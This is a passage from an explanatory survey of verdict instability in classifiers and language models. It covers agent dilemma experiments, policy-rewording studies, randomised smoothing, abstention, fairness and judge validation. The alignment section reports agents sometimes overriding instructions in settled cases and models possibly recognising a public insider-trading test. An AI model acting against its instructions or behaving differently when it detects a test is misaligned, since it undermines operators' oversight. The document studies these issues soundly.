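Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye rather than by counting flips. Newer models may also behave differently. *Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similarly uneven boundary in a model adapted to tabular data and suggests that reading numbers as text contributes to the unevenness. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) describes the earlier maps as preliminary and limited to toy tasks. Zhao and colleagues did use real text collections, including one for detecting hate speech, but they reduced each text to two coordinates and showed the model only those, so the maps don't show how a model classifies the texts themselves.

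### Rising stakes and changing words

Libert and colleagues tested sequences written in ordinary language. They gave language models the role of an agent, a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, and presented three dilemmas. In each one the model either takes a particular action or doesn't, and both choices are defensible:

- **Chemical spill.** An agent that monitors a factory detects a leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The possible harm rises from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school.
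- **Smart-home sale.** A support agent has instructions to recommend upgrades that suit a customer's needs. The customer is elderly and confused, and has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. The price rises from a trivial fee to half of the customer's monthly pension.
- **Data policy.** A possible customer of a financial service asks how it handles personal data. The agent knows the answer but has instructions to send people a link instead. The data in question range from a name and email address to financial and medical records.

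Each dilemma had 25 versions, combining five levels of stakes with five paraphrases. Libert and colleagues ran each version 100 times on each of nine models, at a temperature of 0.7, and recorded the verdict rate, their term for the share of runs in which the model took the action. They also ran each dilemma 1,000 times per model with extra facts that settled it, namely that everyone affected wanted the same option and those in charge had permitted it.

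From these runs they calculated four scores:

- Monotonicity is the ratio of net to total movement in the verdict rate as the stakes rise, with the correction for chance described earlier.
- Stability compares the paraphrases at each level. It is 1 if they differ by no more than chance, and 0 if some always produce the action and the rest never do, in as even a split as possible. If the five rates were 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% at every level, stability would be 0.60.
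- Decisiveness is 1 if the average rate at every level is 0% or 100%, and 0 if it is always 50%.
- Pareto viability uses the settled cases. It is 1 if the model always chooses the option everyone wants, and 0 if it does so half the time.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The last column of the table gives the largest difference in verdict rate between two paraphrases at the same level of the same dilemma.

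| Model | Chemical spill | Data policy | Smart-home sale | Largest gap between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 points |
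| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

The models mostly responded to the stakes in an orderly way. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma scored below 0.9 on monotonicity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4, one of the exceptions, recommended the upgrade less and less often up to the fourth price level, then more often at the fifth.

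But paraphrasing alone could change the verdict rate by up to 99 percentage points, from almost never taking the action to almost always taking it. Random variation can't explain gaps this large. With 100 runs per paraphrase and a true rate of one half, the highest and lowest of five rates would differ by about 12 points on average by chance alone. Each figure in the last column is the largest of 15 gaps, though, so it shows the worst case, not the usual effect of a paraphrase.

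A model can score well on monotonicity and still be this sensitive to wording, because the monotonicity score uses the average over the five paraphrases. Suppose the model acts at every level with paraphrase A, from level 2 upwards with B, from level 3 with C, from level 4 with D and only at level 5 with E. The average rates for levels 1 to 5 are then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, which gives a perfect monotonicity score. At level 3, however, the model always acts with A, B and C and never with D and E, a gap of 100 points. Reversals within single paraphrases could also cancel out in the average.

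A model can also easily get a high monotonicity score without responding to the stakes at all. A model that always acts scores 1, and so does one that decides by tossing a coin, apart from chance variation. In the data-policy dilemma, most models' rates hardly changed with the sensitivity of the data.

Averaging also affects the decisiveness score, so a low score doesn't show that a model gives the same prompt different verdicts. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20 in the data-policy dilemma, and Libert and colleagues conclude from this that the same prompt led to opposite verdicts about half the time. But in the example with five cut-offs, the average rate at level 3 is 60%, which would give a decisiveness of only 0.04 at that level, although each prompt gets the same verdict every time it is run. Telling random verdicts from ones that depend on wording requires the separate rates for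 each paraphrase.

### Whether unstable verdicts rule out alignment

Libert and colleagues argue that an AI system can be aligned, or made to act according to human values or intentions, only if it has a coherent policy, meaning that its verdicts change when, and only when, something relevant changes. No model showed such a policy across all three dilemmas. From this they draw the sweeping conclusion that agents built on language models are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply".

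Their account of the study's limits supports a weaker conclusion. They used three dilemmas, each with a scripted history that leads to one decision, and they don't claim to have measured how models judge in open-ended use. They argue, plausibly but without testing it, that a model whose verdicts are unstable in a controlled setting will also be unstable in a less controlled one. Real use could differ, for instance because an agent might have time to ask a question before acting.

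The choice of dilemmas matters even more, because Libert and colleagues picked cases where both options are defensible. An agent that is inconsistent in such cases may still be reliable where one option is plainly wrong. In the insider-trading experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B made no illegal trades in 27,000 runs with altered wording. The researchers point out that these models may have learned to recognize the test, which was already public. If so, the result is weak evidence of how they would behave in new situations.

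The settled cases are better evidence for the paper's conclusion because they have a right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43 on the settled version of the data-policy dilemma, meaning it chose the agreed option in about 72% of runs. In some of the others, it still chose to give the customer the details, even though the legal team had said that the documents contained errors and the customer preferred the link. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the agreed option in only 63% of runs of the smart-home sale. GPT-5.4 was right every time in the settled data-policy dilemma, although its verdicts in the unsettled version were among the less stable ones. A model can therefore be unstable on an unsettled dilemma and still answer correctly when the dilemma has a right answer.

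Most accounts of alignment also allow for degrees. A model whose verdict depends on wording in one dilemma but not in another is partly reliable, and four models scored at least 0.98 on the chemical spill. Libert and colleagues would reply that nobody can know in advance which situations are safe, since success in one dilemma didn't predict success in another. That is a good reason to test each use separately, but it doesn't show that the idea of aligning such a model makes no sense. There is also good reason to test with several wordings, because a single wording often misrepresented a model's verdict rate.

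Libert and colleagues do not settle why the verdicts are unstable. A model may have a stable underlying policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no policy beyond its reactions to wording. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. Negating a question or reversing the meaning of the answer options lowered the AUROC of the models' verdicts by 0.127, but lowered the AUROC of a judgment extracted from their internal activity by only 0.024. Where negation led a model to contradict itself, the internal judgment still matched the model's answer to the original question. But misapplying a "not" is a different failure from reacting to a paraphrase, so the result may not apply to the dilemmas.

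### Whether flips cluster on borderline cases

Changes in a model's verdicts would be easier to accept if they happened only in cases where people also hesitate. Two studies from 2026 suggest different answers as to whether this is so.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models to sort rules into those that a fixed procedure can check, such as one requiring a firm to keep logs for 24 months, and those that need judgment, such as one requiring "adequate" disclosure. He counted a rule as clear if all four models agreed on it and as borderline otherwise. He then reworded the rules, first by wrapping each one in neutral phrases from a fixed template and separately by having a language model paraphrase it. The table shows how many rules got contradictory labels from the same model.

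| Model | Template, borderline | Template, clear | Paraphrase, borderline | Paraphrase, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% |

With the template, Claude Opus and GPT-4o flipped their labels much more often on borderline rules than on clear ones. Claude Sonnet showed little difference, and Llama flipped more often on the clear rules. With paraphrases, the concentration of flips on borderline rules was strong for the two Claude models and weak for the others. Even within this study, how much flips clustered on borderline rules depended on the model and the kind of rewording.

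Weng and colleagues found almost no clustering when they reworded safety policies. They gave language models a policy and a record of what an agent had done, and asked for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". People had already labeled each record twice, once under strict instructions and once under lenient ones. Weng and colleagues called a record clear if the two labels agreed and ambiguous if they differed.

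The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways meant to keep its meaning: they changed the sentence structure, used synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front. They also ran the original policy three times at temperature zero and subtracted the rate at which those verdicts disagreed from the rate at which verdicts changed after a rewrite. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which changes what counts as unsafe.

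| Model | Reworded policy, clear | Reworded policy, ambiguous | Strict to lenient, clear | Strict to lenient, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Gemini's high figures for rewording count every unreadable answer as a flip. Without those answers, the figure for clear records is about 6.5%.

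Rewording the policy flipped verdicts on clear records nearly as often as on ambiguous ones. For Claude and DeepSeek, moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect of the three rewrites. In one case, an agent had republished a public-health article. People labelled it safe under both sets of instructions, and DeepSeek judged it "safe" in all three runs with the original policy. When the policy was rewritten with synonyms or with the exceptions first, DeepSeek's verdict changed to "unsafe", and its explanation cited copyright.

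Relaxing the policy changed far more verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", and it affected a larger share of ambiguous records than clear ones. That is partly because ambiguous records are defined as those that people labelled differently under strict and lenient instructions. More surprisingly, 30% to 68% of the models' verdicts also changed on clear records, where people's labels didn't. Weng and colleagues treat these flips as the proper response to a looser policy, but most of them look excessive when compared with the human labels. The comparison is imperfect, since under the strict policy the models had to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the people who labelled the records may have had different instructions.

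#### How the designs could produce different results

Several differences between the two studies could explain why flips clustered in one and not in the other.

The most important difference between the studies is how they define a borderline case. Rhodes counted a rule as borderline when his models disagreed about it, then measured the stability of those same models. Suppose three models always say that a rule needs judgment, while the fourth's answer depends on the wording. If the fourth dissents on the original wording, the rule counts as borderline, and that model's later flips count as flips on a borderline rule. This definition tends to put unstable rules in the borderline group, because models are less likely to be unanimous when one of them gives varying answers. The human labels that Weng and colleagues used don't have this problem, but they may have little to do with how close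 a record is to a model's boundary. Singh and Pakrashi found such a mismatch between people and models for images.

The studies also changed different parts of the input. Rhodes reworded the rule the model had to classify, while Weng and colleagues kept the record fixed and reworded the policy, which can shift the boundary for both clear and ambiguous records.

The two studies also counted flips differently. Rhodes counted a rule if any of its reworded versions led to a contradiction, so each rule had several chances to be counted. Weng and colleagues compared one rewrite at a time and subtracted the disagreement between identical runs. If verdicts on ambiguous records vary more between identical runs, that subtraction removes some of the clustering of flips in those records.

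Weng and colleagues also had only 50 ambiguous records for three of the four models. With three rewrites of each record, the standard error of the flip rate is at least about two percentage points. They could have missed a difference of a few points, but not one as large as that between 5% and 33%.

Other studies suggest that flips depend more on each model's own boundary than on anything people would notice about the case. For pairs of models that Weng and colleagues tested, fewer than a fifth of the records that flipped for at least one model flipped for both. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how often potentially biasing cues changed the verdicts of eight models on 972 items. Differences between items accounted for only 17% of the variation in the tendency to flip.

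In *Judged in Company* (2026), models judged several items in one prompt, and the verdict on an item depended on which other items were in the prompt. Across six such batches, between 24.5% and 49.9% of items got at least one different verdict. The researchers predicted these shares to within 0.4 percentage points on average by giving each item a position on a hidden scale and assuming a threshold for the verdict. On this account, verdicts change most easily for the items closest to the threshold, whether or not people find those items difficult.

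People can also find a case unclear for two reasons. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity, in which a word such as "harmful" has several meanings. Either could explain why the strict and lenient labels differ. A rewrite that specifies the meaning might make an ambiguous case clear, but it would leave a vague one borderline.

#### A larger model

Weng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, which is much more capable than the other four models. Rewording flipped its verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did. Relaxing the policy flipped 59% of them, all from "unsafe" to "safe". A model that responds to the policy's meaning should behave this way.

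They still rate it "fragile", because 31% of its flips occurred on clear records under rewrites that kept the meaning. That figure is not adjusted for flips between identical runs, which disagreed 6.3% of the time. Rewording did not raise this rate, so the flips on clear records may be random. If so, the remedy would be to repeat each judgment rather than rewrite the policy.

A model that is stable under one policy may not be stable under another. When Weng and colleagues tested the four smaller models on a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from least to most sensitive to rewording. Its excess flip rate rose from 1.1% to 6.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%.

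### Turning "slightly" into a number

Policies often set their thresholds with vague words, such as "clearly and significantly" in the lenient policy from the safety tests. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, studied how Claude Haiku 4.5 converts such words into numbers. Tabach told the model that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation and asked it to set the share of their time. Other prompts replaced "slightly" with one of nine other words. Tabach ran each prompt 30 times.

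At temperature zero, the ten words produced only five different median shares:

- "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, in every run.
- "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have read it as a call for restraint.
- "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" gave 60% or 65%.
- "Drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%.

The model kept the words in rough order but ignored several distinctions that a user might intend. The 50% figure may be the model's default for any increase rather than its interpretation of "slightly". Tabach didn't rule this out by including a prompt that asked for more time without a word like "slightly".

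When the prompt also stated the current share, the choice of word mattered less as that share rose. From a starting share of 0% or 5%, strong words led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones. From 50%, the difference was 5 points. From 75%, the median was 80% for all ten words. Some narrowing makes sense because a share of 75% can rise by at most 25 points, but the model could still have given a higher share for a drastic increase than for a slight one.

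Near the upper limit, the choice of word also affected whether the model made any change at all. From a starting share of 89%, it made a small increase in all 30 runs with each of the five weakest words. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it made no change in any run, usually giving the reason that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Drastically" led to an increase in 28 of 30 runs, but its near-synonym "dramatically" did so in only one.

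Tabach tested one model on one artificial task and didn't test people, who might also treat "slightly" and "mildly" as equal. He ordered the ten words himself, loosely following a standard grammar of English. Raising the temperature to 0.7 spread the answers out but left the overall pattern much the same. When a prompt gave an exact figure instead of a vague word, the model set that figure.

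## Smoothing, abstention and graded outputs

Some flips are unavoidable, so a remedy can only move them, reduce their number or make them less harmful. The main remedies are averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input, passing unclear inputs to a person, and replacing labels with probabilities.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, into a more stable one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines an image's smoothed label as the label the base classifier is most likely to give a noisy copy of the image. A noisy copy is the image with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each pixel value.

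The vote can remove flips caused by small regions that the base classifier mislabels. Suppose brightening a photograph of a cat takes it through a strip 0.1 units wide where the base classifier's label is "fox", with "cat" on both sides. If σ is 0.5 and the strip has flat edges, a noisy copy of an image in the middle of the strip lands inside it only about 8% of the time. The other copies are labelled "cat", so the smoothed label stays "cat" throughout. The vote would also remove a narrow strip where "fox" was the right label.

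Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear classifier with two labels leaves every label unchanged. Such a classifier has a single flat boundary, and noise is as likely to push an image towards the boundary as away from it, so most noisy copies stay on the image's own side.

The guarantee depends on how clearly the top label wins the vote. If the base classifier gives noisy copies the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation shorter than

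R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed label. R is called the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, these probabilities give a radius of 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A perturbation of that length could change one pixel value by 163 of its 255 steps, or 100 values by 16 steps each.

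The worst case in the proof is the base classifier that would lose votes fastest as the image moves in some direction. With two labels, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. If it gives 90% of the copies the top label, its boundary is 1.28 × σ, or 0.64, away, and the vote is tied once the image has moved that far. Any other classifier that starts with 90% of the vote keeps at least half the vote up to that distance. The formula is therefore the best possible given only the two probabilities.

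| Top label's share of the vote | Runner-up's share | Certified radius, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.16 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 |
| 51% | 49% | 0.013 |

The smoothed classifier's boundary lies where the vote is tied, so images with nearly tied votes get almost no guarantee. A radius of 0.013 covers little more than a three-step change in a single pixel value. A better proof could not help an image on the boundary itself, because some of the images closest to it have a different label.

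### What the guarantee costs

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use one minus this limit for p_B.
4. If the lower limit is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

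Certifying each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Large radii take especially many copies to certify, because even a unanimous vote can't prove that p_A is exactly 1. With σ = 0.5, 100 unanimous copies certify a radius of at most 0.75, and 100,000 certify at most 1.9, about two and a half times as large.

Finding the smoothed label without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained if the top two labels were too close to tell apart. With σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The extra copies narrow the band around the boundary where the program abstains, but they don't move the boundary.

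The noise also lowers accuracy. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, roughly the length of a medium-bright photograph itself. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images, but much of the detail is still lost. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the smoothed versions did worse. More noise lowered accuracy further but allowed larger radii:

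| Noise level σ | Correct | Correct and certified | Radius of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 3.0 |

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy less than smoothing does, but it lacks smoothing's guarantee that the label will stay the same under every perturbation within the radius, including attacks that nobody has tried. A guarantee of stability doesn't mean that the label is correct, or that it should stay the same when the content of the picture changes.

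### Cheaper certificates

*RRISE* (2026) points out that certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, at 110 seconds per image. Three methods from 2026 predict the outcome of most of the repeated runs instead of performing them.

*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares. A single round of conformal calibration then turns these predictions into radii that hold with high probability. Kalita and Singh used the same kind of procedure for their certificate.

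*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs the classifier once and calculates how noise would spread its scores, treating most of the network as linear around the image. The method then draws samples from the calculated distribution instead of running the network on noisy copies. This cut computation almost tenfold, and by up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4. It also avoids training on noisy images. Lin and colleagues argue theoretically that the certificates remain valid, but the linear approximation is meant for small noise. Drawing more samples can't reveal an error in the approximation, because the samples come from the distribution it produced.

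Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a test that needs only one run of the model, such as whether the top score exceeds a cut-off, though choosing the label still takes 50 runs. They use unlabelled calibration images to set the cut-off so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test after a perturbation has flipped their label. The table shows their results for ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14.

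| Method | Images certified | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then full smoothing if it fails | 72.4% | 829 |

The combined method certifies slightly more images than full smoothing because the low-compute test also passes some that smoothing rejects. Unlike Kalita and Singh's certificate, which covers six chosen changes, this one covers every perturbation up to the radius. But its guarantee is weaker than smoothing's, which applies to each image. The 5% limit is an average over all inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues note that it may not hold within a particular class or group. The certificate is least reliable for inputs near the boundary, because only those within 0.14 of it can flip under a perturbation up to the radius.

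### Referring unclear cases to a person

Abstention can also be a deliberate policy. A classifier can pass an input to a person whenever its own label would be too risky, and Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, gives the best cut-off. Suppose a wrong label costs e, a review by a person costs r, and a correct label costs nothing. If the top label has probability p of being right, the expected cost of using it is e × (1 − p). A review is cheaper when this is more than r, so the rule is to refer the input if

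p < 1 − r/e.

If an error costs 10 and a review costs 2, the classifier should refer every input whose top probability is below 80%. With two labels, the top probability is always at least 50%, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile.

In the morph from cat to dog, suppose the probability of "dog" follows the S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 57.5 and a steepness of 0.2. Images 51 to 64 then go to a person. Two flips replace the old one from "cat" to "dog" between images 57 and 58. The output now changes from "cat" to "refer" between images 50 and 51, and from "refer" to "dog" between images 64 and 65.

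Each of these flips does less harm than the old one. At the old boundary, the expected loss was almost 5, and a flip could turn a correct label into an error, adding 10 to the loss. At the new boundaries, the expected loss is about 2. A flip to "refer" adds 2 if the classifier's label was right and reduces the loss by 8 if it was wrong. The classifier no longer gives opposite labels to two nearly identical inputs, although the reviewer still may.

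The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong 10% of the time, the true cost of a review is 3 and the cut-off falls to 70%. A borderline case may have no right answer. A review can still be worthwhile, because somebody can explain the decision and the person affected can appeal. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* notes that verdicts from language models usually lack such safeguards.

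Chow's rule also depends on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. It doesn't catch confident errors, including many caused by adversarial examples. An attacker could also cause abstentions to flood the reviewers with work. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that the program usually abstains.

A system can refer cases to people based on whether a language model's verdicts are consistent, instead of using a probability. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a moderation system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy, because the policy's wording may need clarifying. This method would probably miss many unclear cases, because for most of the models Weng and colleagues tested,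 a single rewording seldom changed the verdict on an ambiguous record. More paraphrases would find more unstable verdicts, but a model can still give the same verdict every time on a case that people disagree about.

### Borderline cases of "borderline"

The edges of the referral band are as sharp as the boundary they replaced. Image 51 goes to a person and image 50 doesn't, though nobody can see a difference between them. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, because the word "borderline" has borderline cases of its own. Adding a "nearly borderline" label on each side of the band would create four boundaries instead of two.

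Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov imagine a woman, Aliya, who can call some sand a heap, something other than a heap, both, or neither. Each answer is definite even if "heap" is vague, so if she is consistent, her answers still change sharply somewhere.

Abstention gives a reason for putting the cut-off in one place rather than another, because its position follows from the costs. Those costs are rough estimates, but small mistakes in placing the cut-off matter little. At image 50, using the label has an expected cost of about 1.8, compared with 2 for a review. At image 51, using the label costs about 2.1. Moving the cut-off by one image in either direction would add less than 0.2, or 2% of the cost of an error, to the expected cost.

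### Probabilities that change gradually

A label can only switch from one class to another, but a probability can change gradually between 0 and 1. In the same morph, the probability of "dog" never rises by more than 5 percentage points from one image to the next. But a network's probabilities can also jump, as they did for Rosenfeld and colleagues' picture of butterflies.

Randomised smoothing limits how fast the shares of the vote can change. A result that Cohen and colleagues cite implies that, with σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.01 can raise a label's share from 50% to at most 50.8%. Reporting the shares along with the winning label preserves this gradual change, which the label alone would hide, and lets the user see when the vote was close.

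Dwork and colleagues (2012) made gradual change a condition of fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their principle, called individual fairness, is that similar people should be treated similarly. A decision rule M gives each person x a probability for every possible outcome, and it is fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every two people x and y. Here d measures how different the people are for the purpose at hand, and D measures how different their probabilities are. With two outcomes, D can simply be the difference between their chances of approval.

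Suppose a bank treats one point of credit score as a difference of 0.01. If it rejects everyone with a score below 650 and approves everyone else, applicants with scores of 649 and 650 have approval chances of 0 and 1. These differ by 1, far more than the permitted 0.01, so the rule is unfair by this definition. The bank could instead raise the chance of approval by one percentage point per point of score, from 0 at 600 to 1 at 700. The increase from 0 to 1 must span at least 100 points, because the chance can rise by at most 0.01 per point.

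The condition is only as good as the measure d, which someone must define for each task. Tramèr and colleagues proved that, for images, a perfect measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov distinguish probabilities from degrees of truth because the two follow different rules of logic. A 50% chance of the answer "dog" therefore doesn't mean that the image is half a dog. They also show that probabilities don't need further levels in the way that referral bands seem to. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system will answer "dog" with probability 90%, and a 70% chance that it will do so with probability 40%. The overall probability of "dog" is then 0.27 + 0.28, or 55%, and this single figure describes how often the answer will appear.

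### Deciding by lot

A probability avoids a sharp boundary only if the action can also vary by degree. A forum can show a doubtful comment to fewer people, but it can't partly delete one. If it deletes every comment above a fixed probability cutoff, the sharp boundary returns. The alternative is to decide at random, deleting each comment with the probability the classifier gives it.

The usual objection to a lottery is that it treats near-identical people differently by luck. Suppose 101 people apply to the bank, one with each score from 600 to 700. With a cut-off at 650, only one pair of neighbours gets opposite decisions. If the bank instead draws each decision separately, about 33 of the 100 neighbouring pairs do on average. Even two applicants who both score 650, and so have equal chances, get opposite decisions half the time.

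Separate draws also increase errors. If a classifier correctly gives "cat" a probability of 90%, always answering "cat" is wrong 10% of the time, while drawing "cat" or "not cat" at random with those probabilities is wrong 18% of the time. People can also improve their chances by applying repeatedly. An applicant with a 30% chance of approval on each attempt has an 83% chance of at least one approval in five attempts.

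The bank can avoid most of this disagreement by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for all applicants and approving those whose probability is higher. Each person's chance of approval is the same as before, so the rule still meets the condition of Dwork and colleagues, but now only one pair of neighbours gets opposite decisions. The bank has in effect chosen its cut-off by lot, which is a reasonable response to Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov's argument that no reason favours one exact cut-off over another. They observe that people dislike making arbitrary choices and cast lots when they can't justify a choice. But a lottery is hard to defend where there is a reason to prefer one decision, as there is for a clear photograph of a cat.

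### Training on people's disagreement

A graded output is more useful if it reflects how unsure people are. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Singh and Pakrashi later used this collection, called CIFAR-10H. If 60% of people saw a cat in an image and 40% saw a dog, a network trained on these judgments learned to give those probabilities instead of 100% for "cat".

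They trained eight networks in this way and compared them with the same designs trained on single labels. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on images that fitted the categories only loosely, such as zebras for "horse". The networks' confidence also fell sharply on wrong answers but only slightly on right ones.

Peterson and colleagues compared several kinds of labels to find out whether the details of people's answers mattered. For VGG, one of the eight networks, the mismatch with human answers was 0.54 after further training on single labels, where a lower number means a closer match. It was 0.47 with mixup's blended labels, 0.42 when all images in a category had the same average human answers, and 0.34 when each image had its own answers. Drawing a new single label from people's answers each time an image was used in training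 worked about as well, at 0.35.

The evidence that training on human answers makes networks resist attacks is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Under a one-step attack that could change each pixel value by 4 out of 255, accuracy rose for five of the eight networks, stayed the same for one and fell slightly for two. Average accuracy rose from about 21% to 25%. A stronger attack with many steps reduced accuracy to 0% for the networks trained on single labels and 1% for those trained on human answers. Error scores were harder to raise for the networks trained on human answers, but the attack still flipped nearly every label. Graded training labels make the probabilities more realistic but don't move the boundary far enough from the images to protect them.

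Collecting 51 answers per image would be expensive for a large dataset. But most of the human uncertainty came from about 30% of the images, so collecting extra answers only for those would be cheaper.

### When several ratings are reasonable

Companies often use a language model to judge other systems' outputs, for instance to decide whether a reply is toxic. To check the model, they usually ask several people to rate each reply, treat the most common rating as correct and count how often the model's rating matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong when more than one rating is reasonable.

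Part of the problem is that raters usually have to choose a single answer. Suppose half the raters are sure one comment is toxic and the other half are sure it isn't. For a second comment, every rater thinks either answer is reasonable and picks one at random. Both comments get about half "toxic" ratings, even though the raters only really disagree about the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single choices can't distinguish such cases, even if raters never make mistakes. They recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it.

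The researchers tested five models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The people who rated the comments could choose only one answer, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. They then measured how often each judge would make the same decision as people about whether to allow a comment.

With the assumed share at 30%, the usual method selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which matched people's decisions 55% of the time. Mistral Small matched them 84% of the time, so the selected judge did 34% worse than the best one. With the share at 20% or less, the usual method selected the best judge. At a share of zero, one of the alternative measures did far worse, choosing a judge that matched only 6% of decisions. The 34% figure therefore shows how much can depend on information that ordinary ratings leave out,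 but it is little guide to the typical size of the error. The models are also several generations old.

Better ratings don't remove the boundary either. To decide whether to allow a comment, someone still has to choose what share of raters must accept the label "toxic" before the comment counts as toxic. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy decision.

### One reading out of several

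*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* argues that when a word has several legitimate readings, a language model often picks one and answers as if the other readings didn't exist. The paper treats this as a problem beyond inaccurate or unstable verdicts. In 2023, for example, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to look for library books that depict "sex acts", after a new law prohibited such books. The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which passages make it borderline.

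On this view, making models more consistent could make matters worse. If every model gave the same verdict on a contested question, users might conclude that only one answer was reasonable. So a low flip rate doesn't prove that a model handles borderline cases well. The paper makes a conceptual argument supported by examples and doesn't measure how often the harm occurs. It also accepts that models often have to choose one reading to be useful.

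The proposed remedies include training models to point out that a question has several readings, showing users alternative verdicts side by side with brief reasons, and asking a model which of several past decisions a new case most resembles, much as a judge uses precedents. These could help a librarian decide what to do about a book. They are less useful for a program that must sort thousands of comments without anyone reading the explanations, unless it sends the contested ones to a person.
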